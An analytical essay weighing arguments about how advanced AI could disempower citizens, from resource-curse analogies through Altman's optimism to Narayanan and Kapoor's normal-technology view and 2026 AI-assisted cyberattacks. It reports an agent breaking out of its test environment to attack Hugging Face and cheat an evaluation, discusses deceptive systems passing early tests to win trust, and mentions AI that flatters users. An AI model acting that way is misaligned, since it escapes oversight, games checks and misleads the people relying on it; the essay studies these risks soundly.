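Some governments get their money largely from oil or minerals rather than from their people's work. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) use these cases to predict how AI would affect other countries. Countries rich in oil or minerals tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine think incentives are a central cause, because a ruler who gets money from these resources gains little from building schools. They call the same loss of incentive the intelligence curse when governments and companies get their money from AI.

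Their bleakest example is the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has over $24 trillion of untapped minerals. In 2024 an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day. But the country's long history of war would have kept many of them poor anyway, so the example is weak evidence about incentives.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a better comparison. Between 1995 and 2014 both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person, and one autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Oman expanded public services, and its child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept the money, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, explain the difference by arguing that autocrats share the money when they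 fear a revolt.

Resource wealth therefore does not determine how a state treats its people. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing AI by the tokens (chunks of text) it processes, overlooks this when it describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. That description is hard to reconcile with Oman's record.

Norway escaped the resource curse most completely. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. But it had been a stable democracy with capable, honest officials for decades before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research showing that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. Other countries have reduced their dependence by developing industries that need skilled people, as Saudi Arabia is now trying to do.

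Drago and Laine expect two of these escape routes to work less well for AI. Oil states diversify partly because oil, unlike AI, will run out. A ruler with AI surveillance and armed drones will also have less reason to fear revolt. The remaining route is Norway's, which is to build good institutions beforehand, and that is fairly encouraging for today's stable democracies. However, Norway's government has always needed its people. Oil provides only about 30% of its revenue, and Norwegians still staff the country's companies, ministries and army.

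Older history offers some evidence that lost influence can return. Bronze was scarce, so Bronze Age rulers could equip only a small elite of charioteers, who then dominated everyone else. Iron let rulers arm much more of the population. Drago and Laine report that power then became less concentrated and economic inequality fell. But ordinary people regained influence because a new technology made them useful again, and it is hard to think of a technology that would make them useful after AI had surpassed them at everything.

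### A government that lives on AI profits

A simple example separates the effect on a government's budget from the effect on its voters. Suppose a democracy has a national income of 100, of which workers earn 60 and business owners 40. The government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%, and has no other revenue. It collects 18 from workers, who take home 42, and 8 from owners.

AI then doubles national income to 200 but cuts the workers' share to a fifth.

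| | Before AI | After AI, same tax rates | After AI, profits taxed at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 12 | 12 |
| Tax from profits | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total revenue | 26 | 44 | 52 |
| Revenue as a share of national income | 26% | 22% | 26% |
| Share of revenue from profits | 31% | 73% | 77% |

If tax rates stay the same, revenue falls by an amount equal to 4% of national income, because 40% of national income has moved from wages to profits, which are taxed at a rate ten percentage points lower. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) includes the same effect in a fuller model and adds that the pressure on the budget eases if governments tax any exceptional profits from AI more heavily than ordinary returns on capital.

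The government in the example can repair its budget by raising the tax on profits to 25%. Workers now take home only 28, but the government can pay them the 14 they have lost and still have 12 more to spend than before. Everybody could be at least as well off as they were.

Voters also have the same legal powers as before. They can elect a party that promises larger payments, or remove one that cuts them. But they would have less leverage over a government that decided to ignore them. In the old economy, a general strike would have stopped most production and threatened nearly all of the government's revenue. In the new one, if the machines kept running, a strike would cost the government at most 12 of the 52 it collects. A few AI companies could put most of the other 40 at risk by threatening to leave. The government could also stop the payment that makes up a third of workers' spendable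 income.

Profits would then provide about 75% of revenue, the share that oil provides in Saudi Arabia. In the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, corporate taxes provided 11.5% in 2022. Drago and Laine suggest watching the corporate tax share for signs that the curse is taking hold. *Position* concludes that legislatures should pass taxes on AI while governments still have a reason to care about the people who would benefit.

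Mowshowitz accepts most of the argument but doubts that the link between taxes and political representation is crucial. He puts more weight on people's ability to stop working or rebel. Pensioners don't fit either version well, because they pay little tax on wages and cannot strike, yet politicians court them for their votes. This shows that voting gives people some influence by itself, at least in countries where most other voters still work.

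### Cowen's objection that nobody was ever in control

The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), calls this one of the smarter arguments he has seen but remains "very far from convinced". He asks when humans were ever in control. He also points out that any individual would be helpless if the rest of society combined against him, but this hardly ever happens because people do not collude on that scale. He sees no reason to expect AI systems to do so either, least of all Chinese systems with American ones. He takes the cheap copies of DeepSeek's models as a sign of a decentralised future with many human owners and "checks and balances forever".

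Mowshowitz replies that the argument relies on competition, not collusion. An owner who insists on approving every decision loses to one who lets the AI act alone, and spreading ownership widely would not change that. Although no person or committee ever controlled society, the combined choices of many humans steered it, and arrangements that failed people badly enough broke down.

The reply fully answers the point about collusion. Cowen's point about ownership is stronger, because people who owned the machines would keep an income and some influence after wages fell. His point about checks and balances is less certain. Qureshi quotes Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, who doubts that safeguards that evolved at human speed will work for AI workforces that act much faster.

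### Whether people would put up with it

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that the scenario leaves out politics. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse and treat the public as onlookers. Threatened workers have often fought back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise better than the machine-breakers did.

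He also doubts that the loss would be what Kulveit and colleagues call "global and permanent". The European Union's labour protections, the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy and America's looser rules should lead AI to develop differently in each place. Expectations could matter as much as the technology. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people bring about by expecting AI to pass some great threshold. Fear of the threshold could lead them to change how AI develops, or to stop it from reaching that point.

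Some of this criticism is unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether one part of society could restrain another, and they explain why they expect the attempt to backfire. They also say people can still intervene. Their partial answer on national differences is that a country that limited AI to protect its citizens' influence might fall behind countries that did not. The most powerful economies could then be those whose people had the least say.

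But Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues give little attention to organised resistance in the years before a state could suppress it. Duvenaud himself expects that people living on state payments would become something like full-time activists, because persuading the government would be their only way to improve their position. The outcome may depend on whether such movements succeed while strikes are still effective. Jedlička concedes that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order, perhaps permanently, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out. On Kulveit and colleagues' account, resistance that began so late might not succeed.

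### Owners, voters and AI that takes their side

Tom Davidson raises a different objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes. Even if wages vanished, humans would still own the capital, so the income would go to them. If AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. Each voter could have an AI that followed politics closely and represented their interests. Handing decisions to a well-aligned AI might increase people's effective control, since it could be wiser and less selfish than they are.

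Owning capital at the start may not be enough to keep influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Property rights and welfare payments also depend on the state, so they offer little protection against it. People can also keep formal authority after losing real power. Britain's tax office collects money in the name of a king who has no say in how it is spent. But his predecessors lost that power through a civil war and an execution, so this is a poor precedent for a loss that nobody notices.

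Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates to speak for people. In the worked example, a delegate could warn workers that the government planned to cut their payments and help them organise against it. It could not make their strike more costly, so its value would depend on how far the government still respected elections.

Davidson accepts much of the argument. He agrees that states could lose their reason to serve citizens and that power could pass to a small number of owners, executives and officials. But he doubts that these people would lose power too, because there would be few enough of them to coordinate and truthful AI advisers could warn them of the danger. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans with aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Concentrated power and the disempowerment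 of all humans would feel similar to most citizens, but only in the first case could the people in power choose to share it again.

He finds the scenario more plausible if AI is slightly misaligned. People might prefer AI systems that flattered them and played down long-term risks, and companies would compete to supply such systems. Those who insisted on truthful AI would use it more cautiously and control a shrinking share of the economy.

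Other estimates vary widely. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats an AGI that concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but severe outcome. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, sees a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AGI in a way that leads to extinction. None of these estimates can be calculated from past cases, because no society has ever stopped needing its people.

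Davidson's last argument is that a slow problem gives people time to understand it better and to use AI to help solve it. Mowshowitz agrees that asking an aligned AI for a solution might work, but fears that societies will take irreversible steps first. One warning sign, a growing dependence on AI profits, would be easy to see because governments already publish where their revenue comes from. Nobody has a comparable measure of how far a country's laws and culture still respond to its people, so a decline there would be harder to notice.

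## The view that the change is under way and can be absorbed

Altman also expects AI to change society through many small steps, but he thinks people will welcome most of them. His essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) opens with the claim that humanity is "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff has started. The singularity loosely means the point at which machines improve so quickly that people can no longer predict or control what follows. Altman calls it gentle because he expects it to happen gradually, while people go on loving their families and swimming in lakes.

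Altman has been inconsistent about the date. The essay put the takeoff in the past, and in July 2026 he told a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). In December he said that humanity was only "on the eve" of it (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that if the transformation can begin while daily life still seems normal, people could treat any new capability as another sign of its arrival. This makes the claim that it has begun very hard to test, though the reasoning behind the claim is more definite.

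### How the growth would sustain itself

Altman describes several self-reinforcing loops. AI tools help researchers build better AI, which he calls a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" because people still direct the work. Useful AI also earns money, which pays for the chips, data centres and electricity to run more of it. Another loop, which does not exist yet, would begin if companies built the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way. Those robots could then mine, drive trucks and run factories to make more robots, chip plants and data centres.

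In his post *Three Observations*, Altman (2025) sees no reason for exponentially growing investment in AI to stop soon. He writes that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each equal step up in intelligence multiplies the cost. But he thinks the value of intelligence grows faster than exponentially with each step.

Suppose each step requires ten times the resources. If it also makes the AI twenty times as valuable, two steps raise the cost 100-fold and the value 400-fold, and investors will want a third. If each step makes the AI only five times as valuable, two steps raise the value just 25-fold, and every dollar brings in a quarter of what it did before. Faster-than-exponential growth would eventually push that fivefold gain above tenfold, but investors might give up first. The loop therefore depends on a forecast of what customers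 will pay, which is much less certain than the engineering trends.

### Why Altman expects people to cope

Altman writes that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes," meaning that people soon take each advance for granted. He accepts that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but he expects the world to become rich so quickly that governments can consider policies they could never afford before. He thinks a new social contract will emerge gradually over decades. He also expects people to find new work, partly because they care about what other people do and care very little about machines. He argues that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs were fake. He hopes the jobs of a thousand years from now will look just as fake to us, and he is sure they will satisfy the people doing them.

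*What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* says the essay's central thesis is that AI is all upside. That is unfair, since Altman also warns that a small flaw in a system used by hundreds of millions of people could do great harm. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from a newsletter that favours faster growth, more reasonably calls him "hardly a disinterested observer". His company stands to gain if the public stays calm, which is a good reason to check his argument carefully but does not refute it.

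Altman compares progress to an exponential curve, which "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". This is true of exponential curves, but it does not show that people can keep up with one. Altman says the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. At that rate, it would fall ten-thousandfold over a four-year degree. Under Moore's law, with computing power doubling every 18 months, the improvement over the same four years would be about sixfold. Faster progress in AI does not let students finish their degrees any sooner.

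The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, doubts that people have adapted even to the AI they already have. He thinks they have got used to it mostly by ignoring it, and have left most of its uses untried. He also finds Altman's reassurance about families and lakes rather empty, because people did those things in 1000 BCE and would still do them after almost any upheaval that left them alive.

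A more serious problem is that the gains from AI can be real for a long time before the people doing the work receive much of them. Altman reports that some scientists say AI has made them two or three times as productive. Hanson asked why, in that case, their wages had not doubled or tripled. Mowshowitz put the question to a chatbot, which answered that pay depends on bargaining and contracts and can lag behind technology by years. That is a reasonable defence of the productivity figure.

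### Who gained from farming and industry

Altman's main evidence that people will adapt is that they changed jobs after the industrial revolution. Others compare AI to the beginning of farming, a comparison the environmental campaigner Tony Lowes finds much less comforting in the Irish Examiner's *Could AI be as transformative as the emergence of agriculture?* The geographer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Skeletons suggest that early farmers were often shorter, sicker and more overworked than the hunter-gatherers before them. They ate a narrower range of food, caught diseases from living close to animals and each other, and came under the control of landlords and rulers.

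Lowes argues that people kept farming, even if it left them worse off, because going back to foraging became very hard once the population had grown. Suppose a valley can feed 100 foragers. They plant a few crops, which raises the food supply by a fifth, and over time the population also grows by a fifth, until each person has no more to eat than before. After ten rounds of this, about 619 people live there. If they had returned to foraging after the first round, 20 of the 120 people would have had to leave or starve. After the tenth, 519 of the 619 would have had to.

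Each round helped the people who began it, because they had more food until the population caught up. But if farming also brought harder work and more disease, all 619 could be worse off than the original 100. They would be unable to go back even if they hated farming, so their continuing to farm would not be evidence of how well they had adapted. AI could create a similar dependence without population growth if hospitals, power grids and food supplies came to rely on it.

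Industry produced the same kind of dependence. Near the end of the Second World War, American officials considered turning Germany back into a mainly agricultural country. Former president Herbert Hoover reported from occupied Germany in 1947 that this was impossible unless 25 million people were killed or moved elsewhere.

The gains from industry also took a long time to reach workers. In Britain, output per worker grew much faster than wages for roughly the first half of the nineteenth century. Economic historians call this period Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of Manchester's workers in the 1840s. Wages rose strongly in the later decades of the century. A weaver who lost his living to the power loom in the 1820s could easily have died before this rise, even though his grandchildren adapted well.

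The wait was longer for farming. Lowes writes that it often left people with worse health and less autonomy for centuries, and even three centuries is about twelve generations. Most of those farmers would never have been born without farming, so it is difficult to say that it harmed them, but their existence is not evidence that their lives went well. Lowes thinks very few people would seriously wish farming away, but the people who now approve of it are mostly not the ones who lived with worse health and less autonomy.

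Altman forecasts faster change than in either precedent. He thinks that by 2035 people may have gone from solving high-energy physics one year to beginning to colonise space the next. If the gains came that quickly and spread widely, many workers who lost their jobs would live to share them, whereas the weaver might not have. But they would have less time to retrain. Lowes has a friend in his late fifties who writes code for a small Irish financial firm and fears redundancy. A ten-year recovery would be very fast by historical standards but still too late to help his career.

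### Whether the precedents apply to AI

Mowshowitz objects to Altman's history for another reason, arguing that people adapted to earlier inventions because those inventions were tools, which made their users more capable and gave them new things to do. A superintelligent system would be better than people at both the new jobs and the old ones, except where a job requires a human by definition.

His example is chess, where humans at first beat computers. Then computers beat humans, but for a while a human and a computer together could beat a computer alone. Eventually the human added nothing. People still play each other without a computer's help because that is the point of the game. Altman's remark that people care about each other suggests that a good deal of work could survive in this way. Neither writer estimates how much, which matters a great deal to anyone who needs a wage.

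Mowshowitz also points out that some changes, which he compares to decapitation, leave nobody to adapt. A society can recover from a bad decade, but not if its people are dead or have lost the resources they need to live. Altman's claim that people can adapt to "almost anything" is therefore least useful for the most extreme dangers, where an answer is most needed. History cannot provide that answer, because the only societies with descendants to describe how they adapted are those that survived.

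Altman proposes two steps for dealing with those dangers. First, developers should solve alignment, so that AI systems reliably act on what people collectively want over the long term. Then they should make superintelligence cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country controls too much of it. He calls society resilient and expects it to learn quickly from its mistakes.

Mowshowitz considers this closer to a wish than a plan, since the first step includes no method for solving alignment. He also thinks the two steps conflict. A system that acts on what people collectively want must sometimes refuse the person using it, while Altman wants users to have a lot of freedom. Altman proposes that society set broad bounds on that freedom, but he does not say how it would decide on them. Mowshowitz also asks what would prevent gradual disempowerment if power really were spread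 that widely.

Mowshowitz and Altman disagree less than Mowshowitz's tone suggests. Mowshowitz accepts that people could improvise and fix problems afterwards if they were still alive, in control and much richer. He thinks a very rich society would probably treat its poorer members rather well, though nothing would force it to. Altman puts alignment before wide distribution. They differ mainly on whether people will still be in control when those fixes are needed, and the history of farming and factories is little help in answering that question.

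By December 2026 Altman seemed to trust the historical argument less. 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), which includes an edited Chinese translation of his podcast interview that month, reports that he no longer considers history a reliable guide and expects something more like a new Renaissance than another industrial revolution. If he is right, the essay's best example of successful adaptation is much weaker.

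### Whether a change that has started has a fixed direction

An event horizon is a misleading image for the loops that Altman describes, because nothing can leave a black hole, whereas investors can stop paying for data centres and governments can refuse to connect them to the grid. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, says that people can still "perfectly well shut this stuff off" and that mainly greed stops them.

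An incident from July 2026 supports him on the technical point. An agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI could still shut the models down, as industry analyst Brian Jackson told Quiroz-Gutierrez. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney add that the model learned nothing from the break-in. To make it smarter, people would have to start another training run, with new data and tens of thousands of specialist chips. The incident is good evidence that people could interrupt the loop in the summer of 2026, but much weaker evidence that they could do so once AI systems ran most of the research.

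An irreversible change may still leave a great deal undecided. Britain never gave up its factories, but the treatment of mill workers was a political choice that people fought over for decades. In 1833 Parliament banned most textile mills from employing children under nine, and in 1847 it limited women and teenagers in the mills to ten hours a day. The mills could not run without these workers, which gave the workers an advantage that Kulveit and colleagues fear people will lose.

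Treating the direction as fixed can also discourage people from trying to alter it. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) argues that technology leaders promote a story in which superintelligence is inevitable and only they can keep humanity safe from it. Lowes warns that if the Irish treat AI as unstoppable, they may leave their children with working lives that nobody chose, when they could have demanded shorter hours and help with retraining in return for the gains.

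Altman only partly fits O'Sullivan's description. Even in 2025 he wanted the world to start discussing the bounds on AI as soon as possible. In December 2026, a week after OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, he called for AI companies to agree on limits to how fast AI can improve itself, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*. He described himself as a "natural-born tech accelerationist" who had found this conclusion hard to accept. But his confidence that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people was "not super-high", Sanders reports, and he cared more about keeping people in control of the future. Asking for such limits would make little sense if the speed and direction of AI were already beyond anyone's control.

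## The view that AI is a normal technology and mistakes can be corrected

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think people can keep control of AI by managing how they use it, however fast research advances. They argue this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They use "normal" broadly enough to include electricity and the internet. They mean that AI is a tool, that it will transform economies over decades rather than years, and that societies can handle its harms much as they handled those of earlier inventions.

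### Why better models change little at first

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into stages that run at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Companies then turn those methods into useful applications. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use an application, and wider diffusion often has to wait until firms reorganise and legislatures change the law. Invention can advance a lot in a year without speeding up the later stages much. A company can release a product worldwide overnight, but its customers still have to change how they work.

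The main precedent for this view is the electrification of factories. Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882, and the economic historian Paul David found that productivity gains took nearly 40 years to appear. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. Many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor but kept the shaft, the belts and the layout, so they gained little.

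The big gains came when each machine had its own motor. Engineers could then arrange the machines in the order the work required instead of crowding them around the shaft. This meant new buildings, new ways of managing and hiring, and more autonomy for workers. Nobody could plan it all in advance, so firms in many industries had to learn by experiment.

A delay like this gives people time to find mistakes. Suppose a product has a serious flaw that takes two years to notice and fix. If use doubles every five years, the number of people who depend on the product will grow by about a third in that time. If use doubles every six months, the number will grow to sixteen times its original size.

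Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where errors would do the most harm. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these systems still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. More complex models are harder to test. One example is a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. This example is better evidence that complex models are hard to test than that adoption is slow, because hospitals were already using the tool when outside researchers exposed the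 problem.

### How people would catch the errors

Kulveit and colleagues fear that companies which keep a human checking every decision will lose business to those that don't. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree, and add that such a human often ends up approving decisions without really checking them. They prefer methods that engineers already use in other fields. Auditors can test a system before and after release, and monitors can alert a person when it behaves oddly. Designers can give it access only to what it needs and make its actions easy to undo. After the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators added circuit breakers that halt trading automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that supervising AI will become a large part of human work, mainly because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable.

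Self-driving cars fit this account well. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Its rival Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Cruise's owner, General Motors, eventually gave up on the business. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture.

Social media is a poor example of people correcting a technology's mistakes. A car crash is obvious and usually has an identifiable cause, whereas researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do. Companies competed to make their feeds more compelling, and regulators were slow to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Their argument that people correct mistakes is therefore much more convincing when the mistakes are visible.

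The hardest mistake to detect would be trusting a system that behaved well only to gain trust. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations would not give an AI system important responsibilities until it had proved itself in minor ones. This is a good defence against a system that takes its orders too literally, since it would fail early, but a poor one against a deceptive system, which would pass the early tests on purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem and point out that testers can examine a system's internal workings, and that other defences would remain if the testers missed something.

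Narayanan and Kapoor are calmer about this than Christiano, partly because they reject the usual idea of superintelligence. They accept that AI's abilities may grow indefinitely, but doubt that it will be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. They argue that speed gives machines a decisive advantage in chess but matters little in most other work. If they are wrong, controlling AI will be much harder.

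### What they concede

If AI is a normal technology, Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to amplify problems that capitalist societies already have. They list mass job losses in some occupations, worse working conditions, growing inequality, concentrated power, mass surveillance and democratic backsliding. They think such harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence but still consider them extremely serious, and point to the harsh conditions and exploitation of the Industrial Revolution.

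Narayanan and Kapoor also think nobody can predict these effects well. In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they note that AI companions and chatbots that feed users' delusions surprised most observers, while the AI manipulation of elections that many had predicted had not happened. They found the technical predictions in forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about AI in 2026 "eerily accurate", but his social predictions mostly wrong, as he conceded.

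Regulators often respond late even when a technology spreads slowly. In the early decades of the car, people did not consider safety the manufacturers' responsibility. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that regulators might intervene too late if adoption became very rapid in high-stakes work. In April 2025 they knew of no such case.

### Why they prefer resilience to nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can foresee the harms, so they want governments to focus on resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and adapt while keeping its core functions. The main alternative is nonproliferation, which means limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI. A government might do this by licensing developers, restricting chip exports or banning open-weight models.

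Narayanan and Kapoor have three main objections to nonproliferation. First, it would be very hard to enforce, because researchers have published most of the necessary methods and the cost of training a given model keeps falling. Second, it would be brittle. If a country's safety depended on keeping a few models secret, a single leak could undo that protection, and if everyone relied on the same few models, one flaw would expose them all. In the 2000s, for example, worms spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. Third, it would concentrate power in the few companies allowed to build AI, which is one of the harms that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about most.

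Their resilience measures fall into four groups:

- **Protecting society's foundations**, including democracy, a free press and fair labour markets.
- **Building the capacity to respond**, through research on risks, transparency rules for developers, technical expertise in government, international cooperation and public understanding of AI.
- **Preparing specific defences**, such as early warning systems, compulsory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and incentives for defenders to use AI.
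- **Spreading AI and the control of it widely**, by promoting competition, releasing open models, giving defenders access to powerful AI and having several regulators instead of one.

Narayanan and Kapoor believe that the first three groups of policies would help whatever happens to AI. They admit that spreading AI widely could make a superintelligence harder to control, but they advise governments to do so cautiously for now and to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. That advice works for competition policy or the number of regulators, which a legislature can change again. Open models are harder to reverse because a government could stop new releases but not recall old ones.

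Christiano sees the risk of theft as a reason for developers to pause work on their training methods. Narayanan and Kapoor infer from this risk that secrecy will fail anyway and that societies should prepare for the consequences.

### The argument with Derek Thompson

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson called their original essay one of the wisest pieces he had seen about AI. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) pointed out that American growth was average and unemployment was under 5% more than three years after ChatGPT appeared. He added that technologies normally go through a period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up. But he asked what would happen if the essay was wrong.

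Kapoor and Narayanan replied in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By their account, Thompson accepts their view of the labour market but not their view of safety. He thinks AI can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers do not anticipate, and that this justifies "extraordinary" rules to stop companies selling products that are too dangerous. He did not specify the rules, so Kapoor and Narayanan proposed three tests for what makes an intervention extraordinary:

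- It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, before anyone has demonstrated the harm.
- It restricts the liberty of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as companies whose tools criminals misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration.

An intervention need not meet all three tests to count, but the more it meets, the stronger the justification it needs. The table applies the tests to three possible measures.

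| Measure | Restricts before harm is demonstrated | Restricts people not responsible for the harm | Bypasses normal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying people who report software flaws | No | No | No |
| A law requiring safety tests before a model's release | Yes | Yes | No |
| An emergency order banning open-weight models | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Kapoor and Narayanan do not oppose every restriction. They say voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare if it is done well, and they consider American export controls on chips a modest intervention. But they think nonproliferation can delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most. A government that wanted a longer delay would need increasingly intrusive powers, and might have to control what researchers publish.

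Part of their case against extraordinary measures is their fear that such powers could become permanent. The history they cite is mixed. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. But terrorism with dynamite helped expand government surveillance, and people came to accept the expansion.

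The first test is a poor fit for irreversible harms, because once a permanent harm has been demonstrated, it may be too late to do anything about it. Kapoor and Narayanan partly allow for this, since they say that precaution can be justified. They therefore disagree with Thompson mostly about how likely such harms are and whether resilience would limit them.

Their own explanation of why governments neglect resilience also weakens their case. Building resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and they say the US federal government is not known for being good at any of these. Restricting a few companies is much easier. They argue that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking, which seems right, but only the defences a country actually builds can protect it. They warn that governments that fail to invest in resilience may be forced into extraordinary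 measures, which they consider more burdensome and less effective.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

A wave of cyberattacks soon tested these arguments. In early November 2026 Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents. He blamed weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for far too long and that attackers could now find on a huge scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

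The attackers were using AI agents alongside software that security testers had built to find weaknesses in their clients' systems. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, describes how cheap open models made such attacks fast, persistent and inexpensive. Some victims suffered outages, and others lost control of their systems. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave the agent a target and asked it to find a way in. It found and exploited a well-known type of flaw within 90 minutes. An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike said dozens of groups were increasingly leaving decisions to AI agents.

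The NCSC's explanation strongly supports Narayanan and Kapoor on one point. None of the weaknesses was new, and the agency said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, though *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's warning that stealthier tools might change this. Many organisations could have protected themselves by fixing known problems, so restricting AI was not the only possible defence.

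But the organisations had not fixed them. A hospital needs money, staff and time to replace old software, while a criminal can start using a new tool the day they get it. Kapoor and Narayanan had recognised before the autumn that attackers need not wait for slow organisations to adopt AI, and had named schools, hospitals and power grids as particularly at risk. This is a serious problem for the wider argument, because slow adoption, which limits the harm that companies can do with AI by mistake, also delays the defences that resilience depends on.

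Fixing the weaknesses quickly also carries risks. Johnson reports that American policymakers worried about outages that seemed to result partly from a rush to patch flaws AI had found. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but clears the brush that feeds such fires. If he is right, organisations that survive may end up safer.

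The attacks also cast doubt on the claim that AI tends to favour defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that defenders can use AI to find their own weaknesses before attackers do. Some are doing so, and Horne said that the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. But David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expected AI to help attackers more in the short term, because automated defences were not yet reliable enough. An attacker can start again if its agent makes a mistake, but a hospital's defensive agent may shut down the hospital's own systems.

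A laboratory test in December also raised the possibility that good practice will not be enough for long. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models, with their safeguards against hacking switched off, broke into the network in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) cites AISI's estimate that the median successful attack by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

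The network had no security team watching it, and a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The NCSC cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it expected open models to have comparable abilities during 2027 and advised organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so taking a week to install a patch is already far too slow.

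### Which irreversible changes people could still correct

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for changes that are expensive but not impossible to reverse. A factory owner who had only replaced the steam engine with a motor could change back quite easily. Once the owner had rebuilt the factory around electric machines, changing back would have meant rebuilding it again. Slow adoption gives people more time to reverse a change before doing so becomes expensive, and auditing and monitoring help them use that time.

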